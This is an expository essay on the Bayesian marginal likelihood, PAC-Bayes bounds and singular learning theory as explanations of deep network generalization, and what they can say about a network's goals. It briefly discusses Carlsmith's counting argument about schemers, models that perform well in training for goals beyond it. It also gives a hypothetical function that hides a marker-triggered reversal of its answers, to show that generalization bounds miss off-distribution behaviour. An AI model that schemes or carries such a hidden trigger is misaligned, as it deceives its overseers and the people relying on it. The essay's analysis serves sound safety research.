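# Does Bayesian marginal likelihood explain why deep networks generalize, and what can it say about their goals?

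## The marginal likelihood and the puzzle it is meant to solve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network generalizes if it also gives correct outputs for inputs outside that set. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Researchers still dispute why training tends to end at a setting that works on new data.

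One family of answers comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the weights and describes learning as a change in those probabilities. The central quantity is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with randomly drawn parameters would produce the training data. Some researchers use it to choose between networks, and others use it to explain why a single network generalizes. AI safety researchers use related reasoning to argue about which goals a trained network is likely to have.

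### The basic quantities

A Bayesian model M consists of a family of functions with parameters w, such as all the functions a given network architecture can compute, and a prior p(w | M), which is a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. The physicist David MacKay stressed in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) that two models with the same functions but different priors are different models. A network with a wide prior over its weights is therefore a different model from the same network with a narrow prior.

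The likelihood, p(D | w, M), is the probability of the data D if the parameters have the value w. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters once the data are in:

p(w | D, M) = p(D | w, M) × p(w | M) / p(D | M)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which many authors call the Bayesian evidence. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

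p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

Rasmussen and Ghahramani's *Occam's Razor* (2000) describes this integral, the marginal likelihood, as the probability that parameter values picked at random from the model would generate the data set. If a classifier gives each input one definite label, and the likelihood is 1 when it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise, the integral reduces to the share of prior mass on parameters that fit the data. For realistic data sets this number is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the LML.

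The denominator does not depend on w, so anyone who wants only a single model's posterior can ignore it. It matters when comparing models. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds between the models by this factor gives the posterior odds.

For prediction, a strict Bayesian does not pick one setting of the parameters. The Bayesian model average takes the prediction of every setting and weights it by its posterior probability:

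p(y | x, D, M) = ∫ p(y | x, w, M) p(w | D, M) dw

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, so a Bayesian explanation of why the network generalizes also requires the assumption that training tends to find weights in the region where the posterior puts most of its probability.

### The automatic razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The marginal likelihood contains a version of it because the probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets sum to one. A model that can produce many data sets can therefore give only a little probability to each.

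Suppose the data are yes-or-no labels for ten fixed inputs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible data sets. A flexible model gives each of them a probability of 1/1,024. A restricted model gives 4 of them a probability of 1/4 each and the rest a probability of zero. If the observed labels are among those 4, the Bayes factor in favour of the restricted model is (1/4) ÷ (1/1,024) = 256. Someone who began with even odds should now consider the restricted model 256 times as probable as the flexible one, although both are consistent with the data. If the observed labels are any of the other 1,020 data sets, the restricted model is ruled out. The razor thus favours the most restricted model that is still compatible with the data.

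*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter (MacKay, 2003), compares two theories with parameters as explanations of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. If the starting number and the fixed integer are each equally likely to be any integer from −50 to 50, exactly one pair of values yields the sequence, so its probability is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The other theory generates each number from the previous one by a cubic formula with three fractions as coefficients. This formula can also reproduce the sequence exactly, but each fraction could have taken thousands of values and only a handful of combinations work, so the probability of the data is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are therefore about forty million to one in favor of the arithmetic progression, without any prior preference for simple rules.

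Accounts differ on where the argument began. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, trace it to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in 1939. According to the physicist Andrew Fowlie's review *It's all in your head* (2026), Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch put Occam's razor in by hand in 1921, by giving simpler laws a higher prior probability. Fowlie finds the automatic form in Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, in Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980. MacKay applied the argument to neural networks around 1991.

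"Simple" in this argument has little to do with the number of parameters. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed the marginal likelihood of several small models on all 512 possible labellings of nine points. One of their models has no parameters and gives each labelling probability 1/512. They point out that another model with no parameters could give probability 1/8 to each of eight chosen labellings and zero to the rest. On any of those eight labellings, the Bayes factor favours the second model by 64 to 1, although neither model has any parameters.

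The razor can also favor a hypothesis made to fit the data. MacKay's 1992 paper discusses what Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, that the data set would be precisely the one that occurred. It has the highest possible marginal likelihood, but there is a similar hypothesis for every possible data set, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. In the ten-label case there are 1,024 of them, and if the prior is split evenly among them, the class as a whole has a marginal likelihood of 1/1,024, the same as the flexible model. Comparing marginal likelihoods alone is safe only if nobody built one of the models by looking at the data first.

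### The Occam factor

For a model with one continuous parameter, the razor takes a form that is easy to compute. Suppose the posterior has a single peak at the best-fitting value ŵ. The area under the integral is then roughly its height times its width:

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | ŵ, M) × (posterior width / prior width)

The first term measures how well the model fits at its best. The ratio of widths is the Occam factor. If the prior allows w to lie anywhere in a range of width 100 and the data narrow it to a range of width 1, the factor is 1/100. MacKay interprets this as a model made up of a hundred distinct submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. When the data determine several parameters independently, their factors multiply, so ten parameters like this one would give an Occam factor of 10⁻²⁰. When the parameters interact, a common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which treats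 the posterior as a Gaussian around the best fit and estimates its volume from the curvature at the peak.

A parameter that the data leave undetermined does not lower the marginal likelihood, because its posterior is as wide as its prior and its Occam factor is 1. So a network with millions of weights does not automatically have a low marginal likelihood. The Occam factor depends on how much of the prior the data rule out. MacKay used this to define an effective number of parameters, a sum in which each direction in weight space contributes between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly the data, rather than the prior, determine it.

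Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed that whether the marginal likelihood favors smaller models depends on the prior. They fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function and computed the marginal likelihood for sums of different lengths. When the prior allowed high-frequency waves to be as large as low-frequency ones, the marginal likelihood peaked at around six frequencies and then fell. When they changed the prior so that high-frequency waves were probably small, the marginal likelihood levelled off once the model was large enough, and the predictions hardly changed as the model grew. They concluded that Occam's razor applies to the complexity of the functions a prior makes probable, not to the number of parameters used to express them. For a neural network, the corresponding object is the prior over functions, the probability of each input-output function when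 the weights are drawn at random.

This dependence on the prior can also weaken the razor. Fowlie uses four measurements of a falling object to compare a quadratic law with one that adds a cubic term. With a wide prior on the cubic coefficient (a standard deviation of 50 m/s³), the data favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120. With a prior that confines the coefficient to values far below 1 m/s³, the Bayes factor is close to one and the preference for the simpler law disappears. A marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, with each data point predicted from the ones before it, and the factor of 120 is the product of factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2 from the four measurements in turn. Most of the quadratic law's advantage comes at the third point, when the first two measurements have roughly fixed its two parameters but the cubic law still has one undetermined.

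### Networks that can memorize

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalization by the limited capacity, or flexibility, of a model class. If the class is too restricted to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to enough real labels is unlikely to be an accident, and error on new data will probably be close to error on the training data. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights.

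Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could account for deep networks. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard architectures with the same settings. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. The networks fitted them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

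| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

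These figures are for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard regularization techniques, which discourage memorization. Adding them raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they are not what makes the network generalize. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs with d dimensions each, so most practical networks have far more weights than they need to memorize their training data.

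Parameter counts therefore cannot explain the results. Inception has the same number of weights in both experiments, but it generalizes in one and fails completely in the other. Parameter counts also cannot explain the differences between networks in the table. The fully connected network with three hidden layers is about the same size as Inception, but it gets barely half of the test images right, while Inception gets more than five in six.

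Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a preliminary paper addressed to philosophers, that the theorems of the classical theory still hold. A restricted class is required for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a very flexible class may generalize without such a guarantee if it happens to suit the source at hand. In that case, something other than the size of the class has to select among the functions that fit. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite sample is compatible with infinitely many general rules, so no method generalizes without an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others.

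On the Bayesian proposal, the prior over functions supplies this preference. Wilson and Izmailov, whose 2020 paper Sterkenburg and colleagues summarize, distinguish a model's support, the set of functions to which it gives nonzero probability, from how it distributes probability among them. A network can include every memorizing function in its support and still give those functions very little probability. On this view, a data set with random labels is one that the network was very unlikely to produce. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced Zhang's pattern with Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that place a prior directly on functions, so the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks or to how they are trained.

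### Ranking, prior mass and goals

Three different claims travel under the heading of this proposal, and the debate often runs them together.

The ranking claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher marginal likelihood will tend to do better on new data. It goes back to *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, where MacKay reported a close correlation between marginal likelihood and generalization in small networks and added that a theoretical link was "not yet established". Lotfi et al. list Immer et al. (2021) and Daxberger et al. (2021) among those who have since used the marginal likelihood as a stand-in for generalization.

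The prior-mass claim, which is about one model, is that a network generalizes because, of all the functions that fit its training data, those that generalize hold most of the prior mass. Wilson and Izmailov argue along these lines, as do Mingard and colleagues (2025), who attribute the effect to a bias towards functions with short descriptions. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, give a related theoretical result for a learner that averages over a very large class of models with a nearly uniform prior. Its regret, the extra loss it suffers compared with a predictor that knows the true process, depends on the total prior probability of the models close to that process and not on the size of the class. This result is about an idealized Bayesian learner, and applying it to a network trained in the usual way requires the further assumption about which functions training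 finds.

Finally, some people infer a network's goals from either of these claims. One example is the counting argument about schemers, which Joe Carlsmith has set out. Schemers are models that perform well in training for the sake of goals that extend beyond the training episode. The argument is based on how many kinds of goal would lead a model to perform well in training.

Evidence for the ranking claim is not evidence for the prior-mass claim, because either can hold without the other. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood from above, the marginal likelihood is the prior mass of the functions that fit the training data. Suppose one random draw in 100 from network A fits the data, and one in 1,000 from network B, so A has ten times the marginal likelihood. If 10% of A's fitting draws generalize and 90% of B's do, the prior-mass claim is true of B, but the ranking claim fails for the pair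 because B is more likely to generalize despite its lower marginal likelihood. Conversely, if the share of fitting draws that generalize rises from 10% to 20% to 30% across a set of networks as the marginal likelihood rises, the ranking claim holds throughout, but the prior-mass claim is false of every network.

Lotfi and colleagues describe the same gap as a difference between two probabilities. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would have generated the training data, whereas someone choosing a trained network wants to know how probable fresh data are under the posterior. A vague prior can give a low marginal likelihood and still yield an excellent posterior, because a few examples are enough to correct it.

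Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a separate difficulty for the prior-mass claim. Even if experiments confirm that networks favour simple functions, we still need to explain why simple functions should be the right ones for images or text. Classical theory has theorems that link the capacity of a function class to generalization, but the three philosophers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which in any case depends on the language used to describe it. They consider several ways to fill the gap, including the idea that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, but endorse none. Their objection seems right. The prior-mass claim can still describe which functions training finds, but it needs a further premise about the data to fully explain generalization.

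Drawing conclusions about goals takes more than that. Classical theory assumes that training data and new data come from the same source, and Zhang's test images came from the same collection as the training images. Generalizing in this setting means doing well on more inputs of the same kind. The goals that worry safety researchers would show up under distribution shift, on inputs unlike those in training, where two networks with identical test accuracy can behave in opposite ways. Even if functions that generalize held all of the prior mass, we would not know how that mass divides between functions that keep behaving well in new circumstances and functions that do not. To draw conclusions about goals from the prior, we would have to establish that division and then connect a function from inputs to outputs with something that deserves to be called a goal.

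## Theorems that tie the marginal likelihood to test error

Zhang's networks could fit random labels, so the size of the class of functions they can express gives no useful guarantee about their test error. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on the prior probability of the learned functions. In some of these bounds, the marginal likelihood is the only term that differs between two models trained on the same data. PAC-Bayes bounds are the best mathematical support for the ranking claim and the prior-mass claim, but they hold only under conditions that limit both claims.

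### Bounds that depend on prior probability

If someone picks a classifier before seeing any data and tests it on n independent examples, its error on those examples will probably be close to its true error, which is its error rate on all inputs from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This bound doesn't apply to error on the training examples, because training chooses a function to fit those examples, and with enough functions to choose from, some will fit by luck.

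Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a short proof of a bound that allows for this. Before the data arrive, we assign each function h a prior probability P(h). We then choose a total failure probability δ, say 5%, and divide it among the functions in proportion to P(h). An improbable function gets a smaller share and so needs a wider margin t. Solving for the margin gives an inequality that holds for every function at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, and therefore holds for whichever function training selects:

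true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a function fits all the training data, a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for that function means its true error is at most 8.3%. A prior over computer programs might give that probability to a function with a 1,000-bit description. If the description takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, the bound rises to 83% and is useless.

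This is the countable hypothesis bound. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that if the prior is uniform over a finite class, ln(1/P(h)) is the logarithm of the number of functions, and the bound becomes the textbook one that depends on class size. Under any other prior, the bound depends on P(h) instead of class size. Wilson adds that the bound applies to real networks, even though we describe their weights as continuous, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision.

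David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem, from the late 1990s, replaces the single function with a probability distribution q over parameters. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the true error is within a stated margin of the training error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) states McAllester's form as follows, with p as the prior:

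average true error under q ≤ average training error under q + √[(KL(q ‖ p) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is zero when q equals the prior p and grows as q concentrates on parameters that the prior made improbable. If q is spread evenly over one hundredth of a uniform prior, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. The prior must not depend on the training data, but q can be any distribution, not just the Bayesian posterior, and can depend on the data in any way.

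### The marginal likelihood splits the same way

The LML has the same two parts. Bayes' rule can be rearranged so that the marginal likelihood stands alone on the left:

−ln p(D | M) = −ln p(D | w, M) + ln [p(w | D, M) / p(w | M)]

This is true for every w, and the left side does not contain w. Averaging the right side over the posterior therefore leaves its value unchanged:

−ln p(D | M) = posterior average of −ln p(D | w, M) + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

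The first term is the training loss, summed over the examples, when the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The second is the divergence from the PAC-Bayes bound, with the Bayesian posterior in place of q. If the data narrow ten independent parameters to a hundredth of their prior range, the divergence is 46, which is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor of 10⁻²⁰. Lotfi and colleagues note that, with this loss, the two expressions differ only in the form of the penalty. The divergence is under a square root in McAllester's bound but not in the LML.

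Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, turned the resemblance into a theorem. They started from a PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni for losses that lie between two fixed numbers a and b. For a given prior and data set, the distribution q that makes Catoni's bound smallest is the one that minimizes

n × (average training loss under q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The minimizer is proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(−n × training loss). With the log-probability loss, e^(−n × training loss) is the likelihood, so the minimizer is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum value is −ln p(D | M). Putting this value back into Catoni's bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

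expected loss on new data ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^a × (p(D | M) × δ)^(1/n)]

Everything on the right-hand side except p(D | M) is fixed in advance, so a higher marginal likelihood always gives a smaller bound. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 3, and a model that predicts the training examples one after another gives the correct answers a geometric mean probability of 0.9. For large n, the bound on the expected loss is then about 0.32, compared with about 0.63 if the mean probability is 0.8.

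The restriction to bounded losses matters because −ln of a probability has no upper limit. Germain and colleagues first avoided the problem by giving zero prior probability to any parameters that could produce a loss outside the range. They then proved a bound for a class of unbounded losses whose tails are not too heavy. This bound is −(1/n) ln(p(D | M) × δ) plus a constant that does not shrink as data accumulate. In their linear regression example, the constant depends on the noise level and the size of the true coefficients, which a practitioner would not know. A different setting of the theorem makes the bound converge, but the optimal q then gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, and the formula no longer contains the ordinary marginal likelihood.

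### The prior mass of the functions that fit

For classifiers that make no training errors, the theorem takes a simpler form. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, worked with two-class problems and the all-or-nothing likelihood. Let P be the prior mass of the functions that fit. The posterior is the prior restricted to those functions and scaled up by 1/P, so its divergence from the prior is exactly ln(1/P). Tightening a bound that McAllester published in 1998, they obtained

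−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

where ε is the expected true error of a function drawn at random from the posterior. When ε is small, the left side is close to ε, so the error is at most about ln(1/P)/n.

With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and P = e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the right side is 0.100 and the error is at most 9.5%. The prior mass can be extremely small and still give a useful guarantee, because its logarithm is averaged over 50,000 examples. With P = e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ the bound is 63%, which is worse than the 50% that guessing achieves with two classes. A prior that treats all labellings of the training set as equally probable has P = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of 50%, the same as guessing.

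A calculation shows why the bound works and how it relates to the prior-mass claim. A function with a true error of 12% gets all of 50,000 independent examples right with probability 0.88⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁶³⁹². So the functions that fit a given training set despite an error of 12% or more hold, on average, at most e⁻⁶³⁹² of the prior mass. If the functions that fit hold e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ in total, almost all of that mass must belong to functions with an error below 12%. For this network, the prior-mass claim therefore follows from the size of P, if "generalizes" means having an error below 12%. The claim still depends on the premise about the data that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing, because P is large only if the prior suits the source of the data.

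Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P by approximating each network with a Gaussian process, because infinitely wide networks with random weights behave as Gaussian processes. They trained on 10,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, merging each dataset's ten classes into two.

| Data | Network | Measured test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
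| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the three data sets correctly by difficulty. They also rise with the measured errors as the experimenters randomize more of the labels. But on MNIST the bound is more than five times the measured error, and on CIFAR-10 it is close to the error rate of random guessing.

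According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), a key feature of this bound is its prior over functions, whereas most PAC-Bayes work on deep networks uses a prior over weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. A distribution that only shifts probability among those settings diverges from the prior over weights but not from the prior over functions. The penalty for diverging from the prior is therefore never larger over functions than over weights.

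The theorem is about a function drawn from the posterior. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling would. They called the assumption informal and offered evidence from a very small network. Whether it holds for larger networks is an empirical question, as is the size of P.

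### Using the bounds to choose a model

Lotfi and colleagues concluded that these theorems do not, in general, justify picking the model with the highest marginal likelihood. One reason is that upper bounds on error can rank models differently from their true errors. If the bounds for two networks are 30% and 40%, their true errors could be 25% and 5%. This can happen when the second network has a vague prior, because its posterior ends up far from its prior and its penalty is large, however well the posterior predicts. The marginal likelihood can misrank models for the same reason, so its agreement with the PAC-Bayes bound is not evidence that either ranks them correctly. Lotfi and colleagues also cite work by Maddox and others in which PAC-Bayes bounds went up as test error went down across architectures.

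Comparing models also loosens the bound. A bound for one model fails with probability at most δ, but if someone computes bounds for k models and picks the best, the chance that at least one has failed can be as high as kδ. To keep the overall risk at δ, each bound must be computed with a failure probability of δ/k, which adds ln k to the divergence. For a list of models, the effect is small. Choosing among a million candidates adds 13.8 to the divergence of 5,000 in the worked example and raises the bound from 9.54% to 9.57%.

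The guarantee disappears when someone tunes the prior by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood, which is common practice. The search then runs over a continuous range of priors, and no finite k covers it. In the extreme case, the tuned prior puts all its mass on one function that fits the training data, which is the Sure Thing hypothesis. Fixing a grid of priors in advance could save some of the guarantee. If each tunable number had 32 bits, it would add 32 ln 2, or about 22, to the 5,000. Ten such numbers would add 222, which is tolerable, but a separate number for each of a million weights would add 22 million and make the bound useless. So the objection has little force against tuning a handful of prior widths, as MacKay did, but a great deal against tuning thousands of settings.

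Lotfi and colleagues also point out that the bounds cover the average performance of a single draw from the posterior, not the performance of the Bayesian model average, which can be very different. If every draw gets 10% of inputs wrong but different draws fail on different inputs, a majority vote among them could make almost no mistakes. A vote can also do worse than its members, but Germain and colleagues cite a result that its error in two-class problems is at most twice the average error of the draws. A 10% bound on the average error of a draw therefore guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 20%, even though averaging usually helps in practice.

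Splitting the data can give a tighter bound. The prior must be independent only of the data that enter the bound, so we can update it on the first part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The LML of the later part, given the earlier part, is the conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML). In the worked example, suppose the first 40,000 labels contribute a factor of e⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰ to the total e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the last 10,000 contribute e⁻⁵⁰⁰. The bound from the last 10,000 alone is 5.0%, against 9.5% for the whole, although both use the same posterior. The early examples lowered the marginal likelihood by an amount that has little to do with how well the network predicts now. Lotfi and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason to prefer the CLML to the LML as a guide to generalization.

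### How tight the bounds have become

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is no better than guessing. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with more weights than training examples, using MNIST. Wilson and Izmailov note in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that this bound becomes vacuous when the labels are random, as it should. Wilson reports that Lotfi and others derived a compression bound in 2022 that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with probability at least 95%. For comparison, the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularization had a measured error of 14.25%.

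These successes give little support to the marginal likelihood, however. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the tightest bounds for deep networks do not use the Bayesian posterior. A typical q is a single Gaussian that is not meant to approximate the posterior. Dziugaite and Roy chose a Gaussian prior so that they could write the divergence as a formula. Researchers make the divergence small by pruning weights, storing them at low precision or confining them to a small subspace, which Lotfi and colleagues say tightens the bound but makes the network less accurate. Wilson, a coauthor, later called it a misconception that the tight bounds describe unrealistic compressed networks, since networks confined to a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals.

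Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because the tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) are not independent. One can treat each document as a single example, but modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, report that non-vacuous bounds of this kind require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly degrades its performance. Their own bound uses the number of tokens instead of the number of documents. It limits the average loss when each token is redrawn but the text before it stays as it was in the training data.

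They work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens for each weight, and weights stored at 3 bits each. The model's complexity is then about 1/9 of a nat (a natural-logarithm unit) per token. The largest term in the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is this complexity times the loss from random guessing, about 11 nats, which comes to 1.2. Smoothing the model's predictions to keep the loss bounded adds about 0.5. Storing the weights at 3 bits makes the model less accurate, which adds 0.1, and the variation of the loss from token to token adds 0.03. The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of around 2, the expected loss is at most 3.8 nats, far below the 11 from random guessing. But a loss of 2 nats corresponds to guessing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to guessing among about 45.

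Finzi and colleagues found that two of these contributions shrink as models grow, while the number of weights per token stays constant under the usual split of computing power between model size and data. Their bound therefore improves with scale, whereas Lotfi and colleagues had written in 2022 that larger networks generally had looser bounds. The complexity is the size of the stored model divided by the number of training tokens. It is small because there are more tokens than weights, so this is not an argument from prior mass. Zhang's puzzle, by contrast, was about networks with far more weights than examples.

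*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights in the bound with the number of features active inside the model, about 10,000. For Google's small Gemma-2B model, the bound is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a loss of 6.43 on the sample. For the older GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing. When the sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000, that bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to training in which a program checks the model's answers. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to model weights are still vacuous, and bounds the choice of a prompt instead.

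None of these results estimates test error as well as an ordinary test set does. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality alone guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.3 percentage points above the measured one. So the value of PAC-Bayes bounds has to lie in what they explain.

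### Wilson's argument from the bounds

Wilson thinks these theorems explain a great deal. His 2025 paper replies to Zhang and colleagues, who held that deep learning requires rethinking generalization and wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. According to Wilson, the countable hypothesis bound supplies that measure and had been available for decades. To apply it, he trains a network with any optimizer, measures its training loss and the size of the stored file, and puts both numbers into the bound. The file size stands in for ln(1/P(h)) under a prior that favours functions with short descriptions. It is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

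Wilson argues more broadly that flexible models generalize if they have a soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that rules none out. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the order of the term. It can fit pure noise exactly, but if the data lie on a straight line it returns a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a test for any theory of generalization: its measure must differ between real and random labels. The capacity of the function class fails this test, while the PAC-Bayes bounds and the marginal likelihood pass it. In Wilson's experiments, the marginal likelihood fell as he altered more of the labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a deep convolutional network.

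This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theory accommodates deep networks, but it is an incomplete explanation of why they generalize. The bound applies to a compressible function once training has found one, and it doesn't explain why training finds compressible functions. Wilson argues that solutions which fit the data and generalize take up far more volume in weight space than solutions which fit but don't generalize, and that this imbalance grows with the number of weights. He supports this prior-mass claim with experiments on random sampling, not with the theorems. He calls why larger networks should have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions a "fascinating open question".

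Wilson also stresses that the prior in the bound need not be the network's own. Any prior fixed before the data arrive will do, and a badly chosen one only makes the bound looser. The theorem is therefore very general, but a tight bound doesn't by itself support the Bayesian account of the network. A tight bound computed from file size is evidence that the trained function has a short description, but not that random weights often produce such functions. The theorem doesn't require the prior to favour simple functions either. A prior that favoured some arbitrary set of convoluted functions would give an equally strong guarantee if one of those functions fit the data.

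### The shared assumption about test data

Like those of classical learning theory, all these guarantees cover only new data from the distribution that produced the training data. Germain and colleagues state this as an assumption, and the bound of Finzi and colleagues is narrower still, because it keeps the training contexts and redraws only the next token. Each proof uses the assumption at the start. A function with a true error of 12% is unlikely to fit 50,000 examples, but only if those examples come from the distribution on which its error is 12%. If the function goes wrong only on inputs from another distribution, its fit to the training data gives no evidence of those errors.

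The function with the 1,000-bit description had a bound of 8.3%. A second function could add an instruction to give the opposite answer whenever a certain marker appears in the input, which might take another 50 bits. If the marker never occurs in the source of the training data, the second function fits the training data equally well and has the same true error, and its bound is 8.5%. The two functions disagree on every input that contains the marker.

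## Theory of what the marginal likelihood measures in overparameterized models

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a marginal likelihood into a guarantee about test error, but using them requires estimating the marginal likelihood. An old statistical shortcut for doing this gives absurd answers for modern networks. Sumio Watanabe found a formula that works where the shortcut fails. In it, one number, the learning coefficient, governs both the marginal likelihood and the test error of a Bayesian learner with plenty of data. Researchers disagree about how much this explains.

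### Why counting parameters fails

The shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. For a model with d parameters and n examples, it approximates the LML as

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | ŵ, M) − (d/2) ln n

BIC's penalty is a simplified Occam factor. As the number of examples n grows, the width of each parameter's posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter subtracts ½ ln n from the LML. The width of the prior contributes only to a constant that does not grow with n, which BIC drops.

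Zhang's Inception network had 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, so its BIC penalty is about 8.9 million nats. A model with no parameters that guesses evenly among the ten classes has an LML of −50,000 × ln 10, or about −115,000. Even with a perfect fit, Inception would score almost 8.8 million nats worse than guessing. By BIC, any network with more than about 21,000 weights is worse than guessing on CIFAR-10, even though Inception generalized well.

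BIC goes wrong because it assumes that the data determine every parameter. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The second condition roughly means that every small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions at a measurable rate. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out also leaves the output the same. The best weights therefore form continuous sets instead of isolated points, and the posterior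 does not narrow along these sets as data accumulate.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with a volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss of the weights w: their expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss that any weights in the model can reach. Let V(t) be the prior mass of all weights with K(w) < t. Watanabe proved that, for small t,

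V(t) ≈ c × t^λ × (ln 1/t)^(m−1)

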